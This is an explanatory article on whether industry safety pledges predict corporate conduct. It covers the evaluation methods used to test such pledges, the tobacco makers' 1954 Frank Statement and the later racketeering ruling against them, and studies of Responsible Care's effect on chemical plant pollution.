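# Industry safety pledges and self-regulation codes as predictors of corporate conduct

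## What is a safety pledge, and how can it be tested against conduct?

A safety pledge is a public promise by one or more companies to act more safely than the law requires. Companies whose products or plants can kill people have made such promises since at least 1954, when American cigarette makers published a newspaper advertisement known as the Frank Statement. US chemical manufacturers launched a programme called Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The developers of the most capable AI systems now publish policies on how they will test their models for severe risks. Many pledges come with a code, a set of safety rules that an industry body asks its members to follow. Industry self-regulation is the wider term for companies jointly setting, and sometimes enforcing, rules for their own conduct.

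Pledges take four main forms, which differ mostly in who checks on the company:

- A single company makes a promise on its own account. In the early 1990s more than a thousand American companies did this when they each signed up to a government drive to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals.
- A trade association writes a code and makes it a condition of membership, as the chemical manufacturers' association did with Responsible Care.
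- An industry sets up its own inspectors. US nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) for this purpose after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.
- An independent auditor confirms that a company meets a standard, and the company may then put a label on its product, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's mark on timber and paper.

Courts can seldom enforce any of these, so "binding" here means that a pledge changes what a company does when keeping it is costly. Counting kept and broken promises doesn't measure this. A company that promises to phase out a solvent it had already decided to replace with a cheaper one will keep its promise, but the promise will have changed nothing. If another company promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30%, when it would have cut them by only 10% without the promise, it has broken its word, but the pledge was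 partly binding.

### Why companies promise, and why they may not deliver

Outsiders can rarely tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so an accident at one company hurts the others. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, gives stock market evidence for this. It cites an older study, which found that when a drug company recalled a product, a portfolio of 50 rivals' shares fell by 1%. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. Barnett and King's own data cover 92 accidents, mostly at US chemical plants. An accident cost other firms in the same line of business about 0.3% of their market value before Bhopal and about 1.1% afterwards. INPO's founding chairman made a similar point about companies licensed to run reactors: "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

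A careful company cannot easily set itself apart from its rivals by publishing its own safety record, because outsiders have nothing to compare it with. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, points out that disclosure can backfire, since activists may target the one firm whose figures they can examine. Careful companies therefore have a selfish reason to want their rivals to improve, and a joint code is one way to press them to do so.

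Fear of regulation is another motive, and Lenox thinks it is the most obvious one. An industry that seems to police itself may persuade legislators not to regulate it. Some evidence suggests that this fear affects conduct as well as promises. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) used growth in conservation group membership as a proxy for the threat of regulation, and found that a greater threat led companies to release less toxic material.

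Some managers also care about safety for its own sake. Lenox expects this to be rare, because shareholders remove managers who spend profits on the public, or cheaper competitors drive their firms out of business. He makes an exception for privately held firms whose owners will accept a lower return. His argument is theoretical, though, and a signature doesn't reveal why a firm signed. It seems clearer which industries have codes. In a chapter for the US National Academies, Nash observed that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government consider unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

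A shared reputation also gives each company a reason to free ride, which means enjoying the benefit of a joint effort without contributing to it. If the public comes to trust chemical companies, a firm that spent nothing gains along with the firm that rebuilt its plant. A very large company may contribute anyway because it receives so much of the benefit; King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, give DuPont as an example. Punishing free riders is difficult. Lenox mentions New England lobstermen who cut the buoys from the traps of neighbours who overfish. Companies have no lawful equivalent. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors may jointly impose, and a member who dislikes a penalty can resign.

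A scheme can also suffer from adverse selection, in which the worst performers tend to join because they gain most from its good name. After an accident, a member company can argue that it was following accepted practice. This protection is more useful to a company with a dirty plant, which is more likely than a clean one to face lawsuits, protests and inspectors. King and Lenox found this pattern in Responsible Care, where companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members.

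Symbolic adoption means taking on the outward form of a code without making the changes in conduct it calls for. The company appoints a safety director, displays the guiding principles and fills in the yearly self-assessment, but runs the plant as before. King and Lenox allow that companies may do this out of naivety as well as deception. They also argue that a code can leave outsiders worse informed. Without one, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A common code hides those differences behind what King and Lenox call a "smoke screen".

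### What it means for a pledge to predict conduct

In a hypothetical industry of 100 firms, half are careful and half are careless, and outsiders cannot tell which are which. If 80% of the careful firms and 60% of the careless ones sign a safety pledge, 40 of the 70 signers are careful, so the chance that a given signer is careful rises from 50% to 57%. If instead 60% of the careful firms and 80% of the careless ones sign, the chance falls to 43%.

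| Who signs | Careful signers | Careless signers | Chance that a signer is careful | Chance that a non-signer is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of careful firms, 60% of careless | 40 | 30 | 57% | 33% |
| 60% of careful firms, 80% of careless | 30 | 40 | 43% | 67% |
| Every firm | 50 | 50 | 50% | no non-signers |

From even odds, how much a signature reveals depends only on the ratio between the two signing rates. The odds that a signer is careful equal the careful firms' signing rate divided by the careless firms' rate, which in the first row is 80 to 60, or 4 to 3. For a signature to justify 90% confidence, careful firms would have to be nine times as likely to sign as careless ones. When every firm signs, a signature doesn't help identify the careful ones. In the first row, a refusal is more informative than a signature, since it lowers the estimate by 17 points while a signature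 raises it by only 7.

Barnett and King use the economic theory of market signals to identify four conditions for membership to be a reliable sign of good conduct. First, joining must be too burdensome for poor performers. A pledge that requires only a signature does not meet this condition. Second, joining must still be worthwhile for good performers. Third, someone credible, usually an outside auditor, must check compliance. Fourth, outsiders must be able to reward or punish individual firms.

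So far the example has assumed that the pledge changes no firm's behaviour. In the second row, careless firms are more likely to sign. If the pledge makes 10 of the 40 careless signers reform, 40 of the 70 signers are then careful (57%), compared with 20 of the 30 non-signers (67%). Signers still look worse than non-signers, even though the pledge improved some signers' conduct. In the first row the error is reversed, and signers look much better than non-signers (57% against 33%) even if the pledge changed nothing.

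### Separating the pledge from everything else

The natural way to test a pledge is to compare conduct before and after it. The government drive mentioned above shows what can go wrong. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched it in 1991 as the 33/50 Program, named for its targets of a 33% cut in releases of the 17 chemicals by 1992 and a 50% cut by 1995, both measured from 1988. Companies that joined could drop out without penalty, and their commitments had no legal force, though according to Resources' *A voluntary approach to environmental regulation* many of them submitted detailed timetables. The 50% cut came a year early, and the EPA's final report (1999) includes a section headed "Program Goals Met and Exceeded".

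GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already examined the reductions reported up to 1992, some 595 million pounds. Its *Toxic Substances* (1994) found that about 40% of them took place before the programme began and about 26% came from companies that never joined. Releases of chemicals outside the programme also fell substantially. Companies had other reasons to act, since Congress had classed the targeted chemicals as hazardous air pollutants in 1990 and legal limits were on the way. GAO concluded that most of the reductions could not readily be credited to the programme. When a whole industry is improving, a before-and-after comparison wrongly attributes the general trend to the pledge.

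Chance can also make a pledge seem to improve conduct. King and Lenox note that a plant with an accidental release one year will look bad that year and better the next, whether or not its owner has signed a pledge. If companies tend to join a scheme after a bad year, some of their later improvement will look like an effect of joining.

Comparing signers with non-signers over the same years accounts for the general trend, but it requires the two groups to be alike, and usually they are not. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that plants in Responsible Care were on average larger and more polluting than other chemical plants, and belonged to dirtier branches of the industry. No one can know in advance which way such differences will bias the result. A simple comparison makes the code look worse than it is if companies join because they are struggling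 to cut pollution and want help, and better than it is if they join because they were going to cut pollution anyway.

Randomly choosing which companies sign a pledge and comparing them with the rest would solve the problem, but nobody has the power to impose this on an industry. Researchers instead use three methods that work with existing records. According to the Australian Treasury's *Quasi-experimental methods*, these require stronger assumptions than a randomised trial.

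The simplest method is matching, in which the researcher compares each signer with a non-signer that resembles it in size, product, past emissions and other relevant traits. According to the UK Government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation*, a well-matched group can substitute for one chosen at random. But matching can't account for differences missing from the records, such as a new chief executive's concern for safety, which might lead a company both to sign the pledge and to clean up its plant. J-PAL's *Impact evaluation methods*, a guide from a research centre that runs field experiments, gives a similar warning about unmeasured differences.

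Whether a pledge appears to work can depend on the comparison group. In *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick*, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) studied 2,034 plants whose parent companies had all joined the 33/50 Program. Only some of the plants had made their own commitments, and the study found no evidence that those commitments reduced releases. An earlier study by Bi and Khanna, which also included plants whose parent companies had never joined, found a statistically significant fall in releases.

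Difference-in-differences compares changes instead of levels. Suppose signers' emissions fall from 100 tonnes to 70 while non-signers' fall from 80 to 60. If we compared signers only before and after the pledge, its effect would appear to be a 30-tonne reduction. If we compared the two groups only at the end, signers would be emitting 10 tonnes more. Difference-in-differences subtracts the non-signers' fall of 20 from the signers' fall of 30, which gives an estimated reduction of 10 tonnes from the pledge. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, applied this method to 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010. They divided the period at 2005, when Responsible Care made outside audits compulsory for its members.

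The method removes any fixed differences between the groups, including unmeasured ones. It assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the pledge, and the UK guidance calls for strong evidence that they did so in the past. Even then, another change could coincide with signing. King and Lenox point out that emissions tend to fall in jumps when a plant installs a new process or a scrubber. If a company signs because it has just ordered a scrubber, the pledge will look effective even though the scrubber caused the reduction.

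Instrumental variables are meant for that case. The researcher looks for an outside pressure that makes a company more likely to sign but affects the conduct under study only through signing. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger illustrate the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then becomes less burdensome or more beneficial for Dow, and if it joins, all its plants become members, including one in Louisiana that the New Jersey regulators do not oversee. The Louisiana plant's membership then does not depend on conditions in Louisiana. If plants in its position turn out cleaner than similar plants whose owners faced no such pressure, membership is the likely reason.

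This reasoning holds only if the push affects a company's conduct solely through its decision to join. It fails if Dow's engineers carry what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assume that such transfers are negligible and run statistical checks on this assumption, but they concede that no test can prove an instrument valid. In their companion study, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), the push is regulatory pressure over pollution, which should affect whether a company joins but not how often its plants have accidents. That is plausible, though a company under pressure over pollution might also replace the managers responsible for safety.

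All three methods need records of conduct that the companies could not withhold. Such records exist for American chemical plants because federal law has required factories to report their toxic releases since 1987. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. The methods also need non-signers, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that in industries with only a few large companies, almost every firm tends to join at the same time. Every US nuclear utility joined INPO, and nearly all the big cigarette makers signed the Frank Statement. The best evidence on the cigarette makers comes instead from their own internal papers, which lawsuits eventually forced them to make public.

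## Did cigarette makers keep the promises of the 1954 Frank Statement?

Cigarette makers broke most of the promises they made in January 1954. They came closest to keeping their promise to pay for research, on which they spent more than $300 million. Their lawyers were still arguing in 2005 that they had honoured that promise. Internal papers released in the lawsuits of the 1990s contradict most of that argument and show how little of this a newspaper reader could have found out at the time.

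### How the statement came about

Two American surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, linked smoking to lung cancer as early as 1939. An article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By late 1953 scientists had published at least five epidemiological studies, according to the government's case as summarised during the trial by Gottlieb, Sweda and Guardino (2005) in *The United States Government's Racketeering Lawsuit against the Cigarette Industry*. Then researchers produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with tar from cigarette smoke, and the press covered the results widely.

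On 14 December 1953 Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, gathered the heads of the largest manufacturers at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. They met there with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, according to *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, an entry on TobaccoTactics, a website that tracks the industry. John Hill, who ran the firm, persuaded them that paying for science would serve them better than shunning it. In a paper from that year in the firm's files, the writer described the only problem as "confidence, and how to establish it" and wondered how "to free millions of Americans from the guilty fear" of lighting a cigarette.

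According to the Department of Justice's *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a brief filed in the Supreme Court in 2010, the companies also agreed privately that no manufacturer would "seek a competitive advantage" by suggesting that its cigarettes were less risky than a rival's. An industry code can push careless firms to catch up with careful ones, but this agreement weakened a company's commercial reason to develop a safer cigarette. The companies can't have followed it completely, since they spent the 1950s and 1960s advertising filters and low tar as the answer to health worries. In court, they disputed that they had made such an agreement.

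The advertisement, headed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", ran on 4 January 1954 in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. *TIRC Announced*, an account that reprints the text, counts 14 sponsors, including associations of tobacco growers and warehouse owners. American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard, Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds signed, but Liggett & Myers did not.

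### What the companies promised

The companies began with the mouse experiments, which they said cancer researchers did not regard as conclusive. They added that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer. Then they made these commitments:

- They accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business".
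- They declared: "We believe the products we make are not injurious to health."
- They always had cooperated closely with those who safeguard public health, and always would.
- They pledged to support research into "all phases of tobacco use and health". A new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, would handle the money. A scientist of "unimpeachable integrity and national repute" would run its research, with advice from a board of scientists "disinterested in the cigarette industry".

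The sentence about injury states a belief, so although the companies could have made it dishonestly, it was not strictly a promise they could keep or break. Executives soon turned it into a promise. In a 1954 speech, George Weissman, a vice president of Philip Morris, said that if the company had any thought that it was selling a harmful product, "we would stop business tomorrow". Another Philip Morris vice president, James Bowling, told the *Wall Street Journal* much the same in 1972.

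Government lawyers later described the advertisement as promising both to fund research and to disclose the results. The printed text contains no promise of disclosure, only a remark that people were entitled to know where the companies stood. The companies' representatives made that promise later. The committee stated that one of its aims was to make facts about smoking available to the public. In 1955 the broadcaster Edward R. Murrow asked its scientific director, Clarence Cook Little, what would happen if research found a cancer-causing agent in cigarettes. Little replied that "it would be made public immediately" and that efforts to remove the substance would follow.

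### "Not injurious to health"

Some of the men who approved that sentence may have believed it. Edwin Jacobs, a lawyer who represented the industry, recalled that many of its officials in 1953 thought the claims about lung cancer were unsubstantiated and would eventually be proved false. The science of the day left some room for doubt, at least for an executive who badly wanted cigarettes to be harmless. That year Claude Teague, a young chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers for the company. He concluded that clinical studies "tend to confirm the relationship" between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. But he called the animal tests "extensive though inconclusive", adding that they pointed to the probable presence of carcinogens.

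A signer who believed cigarettes were safe would have had to read the evidence selectively. By the time the Frank Statement ran in 1954, the companies had already "documented a large number of known carcinogens" in cigarette smoke, according to a court finding that the Department of Justice quotes. That doesn't prove that every signer knew, but it makes the statement's flat declaration of belief in cigarettes' safety hard to defend as a fair account of the companies' evidence.

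Honest doubt becomes a much weaker explanation over time. In 1956 Alan Rodgman, a Reynolds chemist who later directed the company's research, wrote that smoke contained several compounds of a potentially cancer-causing type and that the company needed a way to remove them almost completely. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist visited laboratories in the United States and Canada and reported that all but one of the experts interviewed, inside and outside the industry, believed smoking caused lung cancer. By 1962 Rodgman called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

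Public authorities were also concluding that smoking was dangerous. A study group set up in 1956 to review the research concluded the next year that smoking was an important health hazard, according to *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians*. *Employing the Precautionary Principle to Evaluate the Use of E-Cigarettes* recounts that in 1957 the US Surgeon General, Leroy Burney, named heavy smoking as one cause of lung cancer, and that in 1959 he called smoking a principal factor in the disease's rise. In 1964 a committee appointed by his successor settled the question for most scientists.

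The companies' public position hardly changed. Weissman told tobacco growers in 1957 that there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for the link. Joseph Cullman, the chairman of Philip Morris, said on television in 1971 that the company did not accept that cigarettes were hazardous. In 1990 Reynolds wrote to an elementary school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases associated with smoking, and encouraged him to tell this to his fifth-grade pupils. Philip Morris acknowledged a medical consensus on its website in October 1999. Four months later, in a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied that this was an admission that cigarettes cause illness.

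A sincere mistake could explain the advertisement, at least in part, but not the letter to the school. The promise to stop selling a harmful product was never binding. Keeping it would have put the companies out of business, and they avoided having to keep it by never conceding that the product was harmful.

### How the research committee worked

The cigarette makers kept several of the advertisement's promises, at least as worded. They set up the committee, which employed real scientists and gave out grants for about 40 years. It was renamed the Council for Tobacco Research in March 1964. Little, the scientific director, was a well-known geneticist and a former president of the University of Michigan, so he surely met the promised standard of national repute. As his deputy, the committee hired Robert Hockett, who had been the first scientific director of a foundation that sugar companies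 had created to fund research supporting their position, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

The committee was much less independent than the advertisement implied. Hill & Knowlton ran it on the industry's behalf, from rooms one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. The tobacco companies chose the scientific advisory board, and the original board included nobody known to favour the view that cigarettes cause disease. Board members or their institutions also received money from the committee they advised. Two members, Richard Bing and Hans Meier, had grants in every year they served. In 1977 Robert Heimann, president of American Tobacco, complained that the council seemed to combine a scientific director and "a quasi-grantee" in one person, which he thought hardly compatible with an objective grant programme.

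The topics the committee declined to study matter more than its membership. Testifying in a 1960 lawsuit, Little said the committee had done no studies of tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke was carcinogenic. This reasoning is circular, since the research was supposed to find out whether smoke causes cancer. He also refused to fund animal experiments because he thought they were relevant only to animals, and the committee sponsored no epidemiology. Together, these exclusions ruled out the main methods scientists were then using to build the case against cigarettes. In 1959, Little listed the committee's research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors. All of these may contribute to disease, and a company would also study them if it wanted to find causes of cancer other than its own product.

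Some people in the industry recognized that most of the committee's research did not test whether smoking was harmful. TobaccoTactics quotes a 1958 Liggett document whose author thought that nearly all the committee's projects had no direct relation to smoking and lung cancer. Liggett had not joined the Frank Statement, so this may reflect rivalry. But in 1963 Covington & Burling, a law firm that worked for the industry, also described most of the research as "diffuse and of a broad, basic nature" and not designed to test the case against cigarettes. In 1970 the research director of Philip Morris said, "We are interested in evidence which we believe denies the allegation". Notes from a 1978 meeting of company officials record that they valued the council mainly for public relations.

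In 1989 a survey asked scientists with council grants whether their projects had any bearing on how smoking affects health, and one in six said yes. That figure may understate the relevant research, because a biologist studying cell division could answer no and still do work useful to cancer researchers. The survey also came late in the council's life, but its result fits the earlier testimony and memos. The great majority of the grantees believed that smoking caused a wide range of serious and often fatal diseases, although the council never acknowledged in four decades that smoking had been proved to cause any.

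The companies' lawyers selected some research projects to produce favourable results, and the companies jointly paid for them through the council and a set of separate accounts, according to the Department of Justice. The companies then cited the scientists' conclusions as disinterested research without revealing that they had paid for it.

The industry's research funding was symbolic adoption on an unusually large scale. Cigarette makers publicised the sums they granted and told the public that even after so much spending, the link between smoking and disease remained unproven. When companies simply fail to fund research, by contrast, others can see the gap and fill it.

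### Cooperation and disclosure

The companies promised to cooperate with public health authorities without naming any authority or saying what cooperation would involve. Some of their actions fit the wording of that promise. The National Cancer Institute invited industry representatives to join the Tobacco Working Group, which was planning research on a less hazardous cigarette. It invited them because it assumed that manufacturers wanted safer products and had expertise the institute lacked.

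Far more of the record conflicts with the promise. In a 1972 memo to the president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying and publicity body, vice president Fred Panzer described the strategy of the previous two decades as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Panzer thought this had worked in the courts and in politics but was failing with the public, and he proposed promoting other explanations for smokers' illnesses, such as the idea that smokers differ in constitution from nonsmokers. The companies also worked together to undermine the Surgeon General's reports. They gave the Tobacco Institute more than $600 million over its four decades, about twice what they reported spending on research through the committee and its successor.

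The clearest evidence on disclosure again comes from Rodgman, though it covers only one company, Reynolds. In his 1962 report, he explained that the company had published some of its findings on smoke but that "much data remain unpublished", either because they concerned cancer-causing compounds or because it might patent something. A later search of a government database of more than 63,000 citations on smoking and health found fewer than 100 papers by 29 tobacco executives, industry scientists and leaders of the research committee. This is weaker evidence, because executives in any industry seldom write scientific papers, and a count of publications doesn't show what a company withheld.

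### What could a reader have checked in 1954?

| Promise | What an outsider could check in 1954 | What settled the matter later |
|---|---|---|
| The companies believe cigarettes are harmless | Nothing, since only they knew what they believed | Internal reports that emerged in lawsuits |
| They will aid research into all phases of smoking and health | Whether the committee existed and had money | Little's 1960 testimony about the studies it had not done |
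| Disinterested scientists will advise on the research | The members' known views on smoking, once the committee named them | Records of grants to board members |
| They will cooperate with health authorities | Very little, since they specified no action | Internal memos such as Panzer's |

The companies left out almost everything that would have made the pledge testable. They gave no sum of money or date, did not list the questions they would investigate, and did not say what finding would change their minds or who would decide whether the evidence was sufficient. A promise to fund one large study of lung cancer in smokers, and to publish it whatever the result, would have committed them to much more than their pledge to aid research into "all phases of tobacco use and health."

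The best early reason to suspect the Tobacco Industry Research Committee was probably that no member of its advisory board thought cigarettes caused cancer, which a reporter could have learned by asking them. The advertisement also gave the committee's address in the Empire State Building, where a visitor might have noticed that the industry's public relations firm, Hill & Knowlton, worked upstairs. By 1958 the American Cancer Society had concluded that the committee's purpose was to "mislead" smokers. Informed outsiders therefore took about four years to become suspicious, and it was roughly another forty before they obtained the industry's internal documents.

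### The Kessler ruling

In 1998 the cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states, agreeing to pay billions of dollars and limit their marketing. The Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute closed under the same settlement. On 22 September 1999 the federal government filed its own civil suit under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress had written to combat organised crime. The trial opened on 21 September 2004 before Judge Gladys Kessler, without a jury, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. It lasted nine months and included nearly 14,000 exhibits.

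David Bernick, a lawyer for the companies, denied that the executives who met in December 1953 had intended to defraud anybody. In Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005), the companies argued that the pledges in the Frank Statement were "not false when made" and that they had fulfilled them over the decades of the council's existence. They also argued that the government had not shown that the pledges affected anyone's decision to buy cigarettes. In January 1954, only 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, compared with 92% in 1999. The polls suggest that many readers of the advertisement were undecided, although they cannot isolate its effect.

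Kessler ruled on 17 August 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers for more than 50 years. She dated the conspiracy from the 1953 meeting. In her account, the Frank Statement presented the link between smoking and disease as an open question, a position the industry would hold for over forty years. A senior Philip Morris executive later said this position gave smokers "a psychological crutch and a self-rationale to continue smoking". Kessler called the research committee a "sophisticated public relations vehicle" for denying the harms of smoking, which closely matched the government's own wording.

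Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, did not accept the government's claim that there was already a "categorical understanding" of the link between smoking and lung cancer by late 1953. She found that scientists reached no consensus until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. But she also found that the companies began their joint campaign of false denial in the 1950s, while acknowledging the link in internal documents. On her reading, the signers were entitled to say in 1954 that scientists still disagreed, but not to deny in public what their own researchers were telling them.

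The judge cleared Liggett, the smallest defendant, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. That outcome is weak evidence that Liggett's refusal to sign the Frank Statement in 1954 predicted its conduct, because the company had also argued that it later withdrew from the conspiracy.

In May 2009 a federal appeals court unanimously upheld the finding of fraud. The companies' lawyer told the judges that his clients disagreed with Kessler's findings of fact but had not challenged any of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2010.

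The penalty was modest compared with the finding. The government had wanted the companies to surrender an estimated $280 billion in past revenue, but in February 2005 the appeals court held, by two votes to one, that RICO allows only remedies aimed at future violations. Kessler instead banned terms such as "light" and "low tar" and required the companies to keep their internal documents public for 15 years. She also ordered them to publish corrective statements about the health effects of smoking, its addictiveness, low-tar cigarettes, the manipulation of nicotine and second-hand smoke.

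The corrections took longer to appear than the trial and the appeal together. Kessler settled their wording in November 2012, and the companies went back to court. Her version opened with a statement that the companies had deliberately deceived the American public. That phrase was removed after further appeals, and the published version opened only with a statement that a federal court had ordered the companies to make the corrections. The first ones ran on television and in newspapers in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

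The companies resisted signs in shops even longer. They reached an agreement with the government and retailers in May 2022. The Department of Justice's *Court Issues Order Requiring Cigarette Companies to Post Corrective Statements* describes the resulting order, which provided for independent auditors and a public tip line. One of the signs says that smoking kills an average of 1,200 Americans every day. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al*, the order required nearly 200,000 shops to display the signs from 1 October 2023 to 30 June 2025.

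## Did Responsible Care make chemical plants cleaner or safer?

Responsible Care probably did not make American chemical plants cleaner in its first decade, but it may have made them safer. The finding on pollution is firmer because two research teams using different methods failed to find that members cut pollution faster than other companies. The finding on accidents comes from a single study, and its two estimates of the benefit differ more than fourfold.

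### How the programme worked

The programme began in Canada, where chemical producers published their first statement of commitment in February 1984, ten months before the Bhopal leak, according to the Chemistry Industry Association of Canada's *History of Responsible Care® Canada*. Signing was optional at first, but once 96% of members had signed, the association's board voted unanimously to make it compulsory.

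American manufacturers adopted Responsible Care because the public had turned against them. King and Lenox cite industry figures showing that favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Only the tobacco industry did worse in a 1990 poll, according to Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*. People who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another. One executive said the big companies had concluded that they couldn't "advertise their way out of it". Lenox notes that the trade association also gave avoiding costly government intervention as one of its reasons for the programme.

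That association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, had about 180 member companies, which made most of the industry's output. Its board approved Responsible Care in September 1988. According to the association's own papers, members voted on 30 October 1988 to change the bylaws and make participation a duty of membership, but King and Lenox date the ratification to October 1989. The discrepancy hardly affects the evidence, because King and Lenox count companies as participants only from 1990.

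Members accepted ten guiding principles, such as reporting hazards promptly to the public, and six codes that together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution prevention, process safety, employee health and safety, distribution, the care of products after sale, and emergency planning with neighbours.

The codes specified practices for companies to follow but not the results they should achieve. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" and preferred cutting waste at its source to recycling or treating it, but it did not specify how large the reduction should be. As King and Lenox point out, a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

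Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had expelled none by the time King and Lenox wrote in 2000. It had recently begun to contact slow members and offer them help, an approach one of its board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

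Members still faced some pressure. The association held thousands of meetings a year, and it believed its most effective tool was embarrassing laggards in front of other chief executives. Some scholars thought that shame, shared values and the exchange of good techniques could replace penalties. If so, members should have cut pollution faster than non-members. Others expected members to relax once they benefited from the programme's reputation, in which case they should have cut it more slowly.

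### Did members cut pollution faster?

King and Lenox tested the two predictions using the federal register of toxic releases. Their data cover 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of these companies were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because simply adding up pounds would have treated food colouring like phosgene, which armies have used as a poison gas. They based the weights on the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal law. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its number of employees and line of business, and scored the plant by how far its actual emissions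 were above or below the prediction. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

Companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care if they were dirtier, larger, better known or more focused on chemicals. King and Lenox measured how well known each company was by asking business students in New York whether they recognised it or its brands. They found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join after 1990 or that clean ones left. They also acknowledge that members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully.

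Between 1990 and 1996, Responsible Care members improved more slowly than comparable non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year for companies and 0.021 for plants, on a scale where one point is roughly one standard deviation. Both gaps were statistically significant, but neither was significant after King and Lenox added fixed effects, which remove lasting differences between companies or plants.

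The slower improvement may merely reflect the kind of company that joined, but this test could hardly have settled the question. Because it gives each company its own baseline, it can estimate the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period. A company that belonged from 1990 to 1996 has no years outside the programme for comparison, so the estimate depends on the much smaller number that changed status. The gap widened to 0.070 for companies, but its standard error almost tripled. For plants, the gap shrank to 0.009, close to zero.

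King and Lenox advise caution about any claim that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported, without that caution, that members had improved significantly more slowly than the industry as a whole.

A second test by King and Lenox mostly avoids the problem. They went back to 1987, when the trade association existed but the programme did not, so companies that belonged to the association throughout had years both before and after the programme began. They then used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how the pace of improvement changed after 1990. Non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The difference remained statistically significant with fixed effects.

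This seems the best evidence in the paper that members lagged. Its weakness is that it covers only three years before the programme began, which were also the first three years in which factories had to report their releases. It also doesn't rule out King and Lenox's suggestion that Responsible Care may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up. In that case the programme would have helped to cut pollution, but mostly at plants that never joined. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions did fall by nearly 50% over the decade.

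### A larger study of pollution

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger objected to this work because few plants changed status, as explained above. They also objected to its data on plant size, which King and Lenox had partly reconstructed from a production figure in the federal register. Plants reported that figure so inconsistently that one whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used yearly employee counts instead.

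They also tried to remove the effect of which companies chose to join. For companies with several plants, they treated conditions at a company's other plants as outside pressure to join, as in the Dow Chemical example earlier. This was impossible for companies with one plant, so for the full sample they relied on facts such as whether the company already belonged to the trade association before 1990. Companies that already belonged had joined for the lobbying and publicity, and the obligations of Responsible Care were added later. The approach is reasonable, but companies that belonged to a lobbying body in 1988 may have run their plants differently from those that did not, in ways that no record shows.

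The version published in 2013 covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Plants in Responsible Care emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than statistically equivalent plants outside it. Since plants in the sample were cutting their pollution by about 4% a year, joining would have cancelled roughly four years of reductions.

The study's exact figure should be treated with caution because the estimate changed between versions. An earlier version, with 2,735 plants, measured air pollution per employee. Its main estimate was compatible with anything from a 2% reduction to a 12% increase, including no effect. The published estimate for the same measure is a 15.1% increase, which is outside that range. Both versions found no average reduction from membership, and this result deserves more trust than the size of the increase.

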